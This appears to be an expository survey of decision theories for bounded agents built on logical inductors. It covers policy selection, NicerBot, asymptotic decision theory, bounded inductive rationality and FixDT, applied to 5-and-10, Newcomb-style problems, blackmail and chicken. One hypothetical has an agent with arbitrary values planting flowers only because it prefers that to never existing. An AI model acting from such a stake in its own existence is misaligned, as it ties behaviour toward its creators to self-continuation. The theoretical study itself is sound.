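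Choosing a policy on an early day changes the result of the 5-or-10 problem with a predictor that reports the agent's own price. If that day is early enough, the market has had time to compute the choice by day 1,048,576. The price of "A_n = 5" is then close to 1 whenever the agent has chosen the policy "take 5", even if it chose that policy to explore. Taking 5 earns about 105 and taking 10 earns about 10, so the agent learns to take 5.

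Running the market for less time would make any agent more predictable but less intelligent. Letting the policy read the later prices is meant to recover that intelligence. For example, the policy "take the action with the highest conditional expectation on day n" reproduces the original agent.

Demski develops the idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The early market has to price sentences about a day far beyond its own, which is possible because even a large day number is short to write. For example, 1,048,576 takes only 21 binary digits. Demski assumes a market that withstands exponential-time traders, so that it handles such sentences well. The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast, because an agent that compares many rough estimates tends to pick one that is too high. If a hundred policies are all worth 0.5 and the estimates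 are off by up to 0.1 either way, the winner will look worth about 0.6. A trader can correct this by betting that all the top-rated policies are overpriced, but only if it has time to go through the list. Demski thinks some rate of growth works but does not calculate it.

### What an early choice solves

This agent handles the 5-and-10 problem easily because it learns from exploration what each policy earns. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it does well if it chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to work out the choice. Suppose the predictor puts $1 million in the box whenever it is at least 95 percent sure the agent will take one box. The best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95 percent of the time. At 96 percent, the agent gets the million every day and an extra $1,000 on 4 percent of days, for an average of $1,000,040. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional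 to its confidence, each percentage point of two-boxing loses $10,000 and gains $10, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

The agent can also solve the hidden-bit problem. It uses the early market to compare the four policies before the bit is known and chooses the best one, which takes 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1, for an average of 57.5. This works only if the bit is still unknown on the early day. In the version Demski considers, the bit is the result of a long computation, so the early market must be too weak to finish it.

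An early choice also helps against a blackmailer who predicts the agent well. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding money if either a disaster is about to strike or the agent will pay on reading the letter, but not both. An agent that decides after reading the letter may pay, since paying would be evidence that no disaster is coming. But if disasters strike on 1 percent of days, an agent with a policy of paying gets the letter and pays on the other 99 percent, while an agent with a policy of refusing gets the letter only when there is a disaster. Disasters are equally likely under both policies, so the early market chooses to refuse.

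In a harder example, an agent's creator wants it to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function, and runs the program only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. If the early market doesn't yet know that the agent exists, it will choose to plant. But the agent might learn that it exists from its very first axioms or observations, and then no market would be early enough to lack that knowledge.

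Policy selection fails at Troll Bridge, according to an argument that Demski credits mainly to Eisenstat. A very early market can't find the proof that crossing leads to an explosion. But the early day has to keep advancing for the agent to keep learning, so the early market eventually finds the proof. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90 percent of the money wants to cross. Demski expected the proof to ruin such a trader at once. Diffractor's modified market later closed this loophole.

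### NicerBot

Demski wanted the agent to explore policies rather than actions because of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. If an agent explores by predictably cooperating, the other player can see this and defect. The agent then learns that cooperation goes badly.

NicerBot is a policy that cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. Take the earlier payoffs, where a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. If the other player cooperates with probability q, NicerBot cooperates with probability q + ε, and the other player's average is

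3 × (q + ε) + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q + 3ε.

This rises with q, so the other player has a reason to cooperate. When two NicerBots meet, each tries to cooperate with slightly higher probability than the other, so the only stable probabilities are those at which both cooperate almost always. Without the extra ε, any pair of equal probabilities would be stable, including both being zero.

The hope is that the agent occasionally explores by choosing NicerBot, the other player sees this and cooperates, and the agent learns to use NicerBot even when it isn't exploring. But Demski notes that an agent built on a logical inductor with the usual choice rule will defect against NicerBot, whether it uses evidential or causal expectations. The agent treats NicerBot's estimate of it as fixed, as it does with the imitator.

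A more sophisticated opponent might demand more. Suppose it cooperates only with a policy whose probability of cooperating is the opponent's own plus 0.3, instead of plus ε. The opponent can then cooperate 70 percent of the time and still get full cooperation in return, averaging 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. The agent averages 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, which is more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection, so the opponent can teach it to accept. Even two NicerBots are not quite in equilibrium, because a player facing a NicerBot gains a little by cooperating with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. Demski thought it plausible that play would stay near mutual cooperation, but had no proof.

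### How early to choose

Demski reasons that deciding earlier is always better if one of the options is to decide later. But a logical inductor's prices on any particular early day come with no guarantees, so an agent that relies on them that early may choose a terrible policy. The agent therefore needs to choose on a day after the prices become sensible but before the inductor learns the predictor's forecast or the hidden bit, which the agent should ignore. Demski found no principled way to pick that day and called policy selection a dirty trick.

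Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent start by looking for problems like the hidden bit and deciding how to respond to them. Demski replied that the market's first beliefs aren't good enough for the agent to recognize such problems. Richard Ngo asked why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto answered that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but also give more control to even sillier early markets. Soto thinks this trade-off can't be removed in general, because the agent has to take in more information to avoid relying on a chaotic early market, but less to stay ignorant of the bit. It could get both exactly right only if it already knew which information to use.

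The agent also commits to the chosen policy for that day. A clever policy might consider what other policies would do and imitate the best one, but the design doesn't ensure this. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without wanting to replace itself.

### When both players want to choose first

Choosing early works well against a predictor that simply responds to the agent, but less well against another agent that also tries to choose early, as Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the best policy according to its initial beliefs, then follows it whatever it learns. Policy selection approximates UDT for agents that need time to compute.

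In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst result for both is a crash. If one driver commits to going straight and the other can see this, the other swerves. But if both try to commit before looking at each other, both may go straight. Demski describes this as a race to make the least informed decision. Each agent has to choose from a large set of policies, which is harder than choosing an action, and it has less time and knowledge for the choice.

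In ordinary game theory, repeated play can support cooperation but also many worse outcomes, and players normally learn from experience which equilibrium they are in. An agent that chooses its policy behind a veil of ignorance gives up much of that experience. It can coordinate with its later self, because both started with the same beliefs, but it has no reason to expect another agent to be ignorant of the same things.

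One commenter replied that opponents can't exploit an agent merely because it thinks for longer. Suppose an opponent in a game of Chicken commits to never swerving. The agent could crash deliberately, and an opponent that foresaw this would not have made the commitment. Another commenter objected that the agent would have to ignore something it had already proved about its opponent, and that nobody knew how to build such an agent in general. There may also be no best player, because in a game with several equilibria the best strategy can depend on which one the opponent is aiming for.

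### Hiding the agent's own action

Instead of handing control to a policy, the early market could compare the actions itself, with some help from the late market. A researcher who posts as Nisan proposed this in the 2018 post on differential privacy that sets out Agent Simulates Predictor for logical inductors. The agent's estimate for action a is

the sum over y of E_k(U_n | A_n = a, Y = y) × P_n(Y = y),

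where k is an early day and Y is some information that the early market considers independent of the agent's action. The early prices determine how utility depends on the action. The late prices determine how likely each value of Y is.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the late market's prices reflect the predictor's forecast. The forecast and the action are related in the early market's prices, so Y can't include the forecast. If the early market's estimates are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, the agent keeps those estimates and takes one box. It can still use later information unrelated to its choice, such as a digit of π that determines the size of a prize.

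Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one person in it. Nisan's agent similarly uses as much of its later knowledge as it can without revealing its own action to itself. To find a suitable Y, it starts with a richer variable X and looks for the Y that preserves the most information about X.

Nisan later acknowledged major flaws in the post. Its theorem and examples require Y to share as much information as possible with X overall, but its definition measures the information they share once the action is known. The result also depends heavily on the choice of X, and a rich X isn't enough. The designer still has to decide what the agent should be allowed to know, which is the same difficulty as choosing the early day.

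### Testing whole models of the problem

Asymptotic decision theory, which Gallagher set out in an earlier paper, replaces conditional expectations with explicit models of the decision problem. Diffractor revised it in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*. An embedder is a model into which the agent can insert any strategy and read off a score, possibly with some randomness. The agent has a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies, and on each day it:

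1. inserts itself into each embedder and discards those whose expected score differs from its expected real utility by more than a small margin, which shrinks over time;
2. estimates, for each remaining embedder, the score of an agent that always picks the strategy with the highest expected score in that embedder;
3. takes the embedder with the highest estimate and acts as that agent would.

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the list contains a correct embedder, in which 5 earns 0.5 and 10 earns 1, and a pessimistic one, in which 10 earns 0. If the agent has been outputting 5, both match its experience. The agent follows the correct embedder because its best score is higher, so it outputs 10 and earns 1. The pessimistic embedder now gives the wrong score and fails the test. An enforcing trader can't intervene, because the market can check the computation that scores inserting "always output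 10" even if the agent never outputs 10.

The agent needs no random exploration because it tries the more optimistic models until experience rules them out. It also takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor if it uses the correct embedder. With that embedder, inserting "always take one box" changes the predictor's forecast as well as the action. Diffractor was about 90 percent confident that the agent would do well in Parfit's Hitchhiker and against the blackmailer. It fails the hidden-bit problem. A commenter suggested that it could use little computing power to choose which agent to imitate and then run that agent with more, but this again leaves open how much less power to use for the choice.

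The design assumes that the market learns each day's utility by the next day, scores each day separately, and can't use an infinite list of embedders. Suppose a button gives an electric shock every time it is pressed. One embedder predicts one shock and then rewards forever, another predicts two shocks and then rewards forever, and so on. After any number of shocks, some embedder still predicts a reward from the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. A commenter proposed penalizing complicated embedders, as some algorithms do when choosing among infinitely many options.

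### A failed theorem and a disputed crash

Gallagher's paper contained a theorem that an agent picking the best strategy in a suitable embedder does at least as well as any strategy on its list. Diffractor found a counterexample in which the agent faces a plain box and a shiny box, and the shiny box itself is worth $10. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box the agent will not take.

If the agent takes the shiny box with probability s, always taking the plain box would earn 1,000 × s dollars and always taking the shiny one would earn 10 + 1,000 × (1 − s). The agent keeps switching towards whichever looks better, until s is 0.505 and both look worth $505. But the predictor foresees each choice, so the agent never gets the $1,000 and averages about $5.

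The proof also fails in a more ordinary problem than this one, which may seem unfair because the predictor punishes one particular agent. Suppose the agent has to match the move of an opponent that uses the same probabilities. Always playing left earns 1, as does always playing right. The original rule mixes strategies that look equally good, so it plays each half the time and earns only 0.5. A commenter who helped invent the theory agreed that the proof contained an error, but argued that the two-box example couldn't arise in the original version. Diffractor proposed a narrower condition of fairness and conjectured a weaker theorem, but didn't prove it in the write-up.

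Researchers had earlier set the theory aside because they thought an agent using it would crash into a copy of itself in the game of chicken. One embedder predicts that the other driver will respond to whatever strategy the agent inserts, so inserting "always go straight" should make the other driver swerve. If both copies use this embedder, both go straight. Diffractor answered that the agent would keep crashing while the embedder kept predicting that the other driver would swerve, so the embedder would fail the test and the agent would stop using it.

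The same commenter was not convinced, because the test inserts the agent itself rather than "always go straight", and an embedder could correctly predict a crash for the agent while predicting success for the simpler strategy. Diffractor replied that the original theory required an embedder to give similar scores to strategies that behave alike. The commenter agreed that this would rule out such an embedder, so the objection may depend on whether the theory keeps that condition.

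### Hypotheses that bid for a test

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer give up the comparison of hypothetical payoffs and judge an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. In each round t, their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

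- **No overestimation.** The average of its estimates minus its rewards has no limit point above zero as the number of rounds grows.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by taking its recommended option in some set of rounds. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over those tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. This record must go to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

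In the 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis is "take 10 and get 1". An agent that takes 5 and estimates 0.5 has to test it. Every test earns 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent never has grounds to reject it. The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 from some round onwards. The agent is not allowed to overestimate on average, so it has to earn an average of 1, which requires taking 10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

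Suppose an efficient program can compute L_t and identify an option that yields a reward of at least L_t whenever the agent takes it. By the general theorem, the agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of L_t. Pessimistic hypotheses such as "take 10 and get 0" don't prevent this. The agent can ignore them because they predict less reward than it already expects.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money each time it wins, while one that earns the reward it promised breaks even.

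Each hypothesis also receives an allowance so that it can recover from losses. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total for each hypothesis grows without limit, but the amount handed out per round tends to zero, so the agent's overestimation does too. As with density-zero exploration, the guarantee can take a long time to have a practical effect. The hundredth hypothesis would need more than 10^4,300 rounds to accumulate enough for a bid of 1 from its allowance alone.

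The agent explores without using randomness, but its choices must still be too hard for the hypotheses to compute. Otherwise a hypothesis could promise 1 in every round and recommend an option the agent would not take. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would violate the coverage condition. An agent that meets the criterion therefore needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, at least if it faces real choices and estimates less than 1 infinitely often.

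### What bounded inductive rationality implies for prediction

Oesterheld and colleagues consider only the rewards an agent actually receives, and an option whose payoff depends on the agent's own choice shows why. Suppose option a pays 0.5, and option b pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a and 0 if it chooses b. A logically omniscient agent would prefer whichever option it knew it would not choose, as with the program that does the opposite of its forecast. The new agent learns to choose a almost always, because it does get 0.5 whenever it follows "take a and get 0.5". It does not consider what b would have paid on those occasions.

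In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box always earns $1 million, so the general theorem implies that the agent learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the agent's choices generally agree with evidential decision theory in such cases.

The same theorem gives a different answer when a hypothesis can compute the predictor's forecast before the agent acts. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the agent will take one box with probability q, and the opaque box contains q million dollars. The hypothesis "take both boxes and get $1,000 plus the contents of the opaque box" gives the correct payoff for every q. The agent must therefore do as well on average, so it takes both boxes in nearly every round. The exploring inductor has the same difficulty in Agent Simulates Predictor and with a predictor that knows only the inductor's habits. The agent can learn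 to take one box only if the predictor can foresee its tests.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer decide against requiring the agent to randomize and to minimize regret, the difference between its reward and what another option would have earned. They use another version of Newcomb's problem to show why. If the agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box earns 1/4 + p/2 and taking both earns p/4 more. Always taking one box gives an average of 0.75 and a regret of 0.25. Always taking both gives an average of 0.25 and a regret of zero, so an agent that minimizes regret chooses the policy that earns the least.

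When two of these agents play each other, they can settle close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee on their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes nearly constant cooperation. The proof constructs agents that coordinate their tests. When one player tests the hypothesis that defecting earns 4, the other defects too, so the first player earns only 1 and the hypothesis loses credibility. The theorem shows that such agents exist, but another pair of agents could also meet the criterion while always defecting.

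### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

In all these designs, an agent's belief about its action is separate from the action. In Demski's FixDT, an agent can instead act by choosing some of its beliefs. Suppose an agent notices that its arm goes up whenever it expects the arm to go up, and stays down whenever it expects the arm to stay down. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, so the agent can't choose between them on accuracy alone, and it adopts the one with the higher expected utility.

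Let x be the agent's probability for some event, and let g(x) be the actual probability of the event if the agent believes x. A belief is self-fulfilling if g(x) = x. The agent finds all such beliefs and then picks the best. If g is continuous, at least one exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If the event is that a program acts, and the program does the opposite of what the agent forecasts, then g jumps at 1/2 and there may be no self-fulfilling belief. With limited precision, however, the agent can settle on a probability extremely close to 1/2, as a logical inductor does.

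Consider the 5-or-10 problem with a predictor that shares the agent's probability. If the agent can make any probability q of taking 5 come true, its average utility is

5q + 10 × (1 − q) + 100q = 10 + 95q.

The best belief is q = 1, so the agent takes 5 every day and earns 105. Without the predictor, the average payoff is 10 − 5q, so the agent takes 10. In both cases the agent compares the outcomes of each settled belief, so it needs no exploration step once it knows which beliefs are self-fulfilling and what follows from them.

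Finding this out is harder. Suppose g(x) = 1/2 + (2x − 1)³/2. The beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1 are all self-fulfilling. But an agent that is 90 percent sure of raising its arm will raise it only about 76 percent of the time. If it revises its belief to 76 percent, it will raise its arm about 57 percent of the time, and further revisions move its belief towards 1/2. An agent that learns this way can settle on 1 only if it starts there. If g is unknown, the agent also has to learn what would follow from beliefs it doesn't hold, which is much like learning about actions it never takes.

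FixDT also doesn't specify how beliefs lead to actions. If an ordinary choice rule uses the probabilities to select an action, the agent makes two decisions, and the second may undo the first. A simpler design would let the beliefs control the action directly. Recent work on logical induction takes this approach and defines an action as something that happens because the agent predicts it. But an inductor's belief about any single event eventually settles, and it is unclear what the agent can still choose after that.

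Other researchers have added self-prediction to AIXI, which normally treats its actions as outside inputs. The extended agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so it has to resolve uncertainty about itself as part of the world. If it meets agents that run similar algorithms, it can use its predictions about itself to help predict what they will do. This allows forms of cooperation that are unavailable to an agent that treats itself as separate from its surroundings.

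### How the designs compare

In the table, "argued" covers informal arguments and calculations that assume the conditions given above. The Newcomb column is about the 5-or-10 problem with a predictor that can't foresee random exploration.

| Design | 5-and-10 problem | Newcomb's problem, equally strong predictor | Agent Simulates Predictor | Hidden bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductor with random exploration | Takes 10 (argued) | Takes 10 and earns about 11 (argued) | Takes both boxes (argued) | Averages about 10 (argued) |
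| Policy selection | Takes 10 (argued) | Takes 5 if it chooses early enough (argued) | Takes one box if it chooses early enough (argued) | Averages about 57.5 if it chooses before it knows the bit (argued) |
| Differential privacy | Not shown | Not shown | Takes one box (argued, with acknowledged flaws) | Not shown |
| Asymptotic decision theory | Takes 10 with the right embedder (argued) | Takes 5 with the right embedder (argued) | Takes one box with the right embedder (argued) | Averages about 10 (argued) |
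| Bounded inductive rationality | Takes 10 (proved) | Takes 10 if a hypothesis can compute the forecast (follows from a proved theorem) | Takes both boxes under the same condition (follows from a proved theorem) | Averages about 10 (argued) |
| FixDT | Takes 10 if it knows which beliefs are self-fulfilling (argued) | Takes 5 under the same condition (argued) | Depends on whether the forecast changes with its belief | Not shown |
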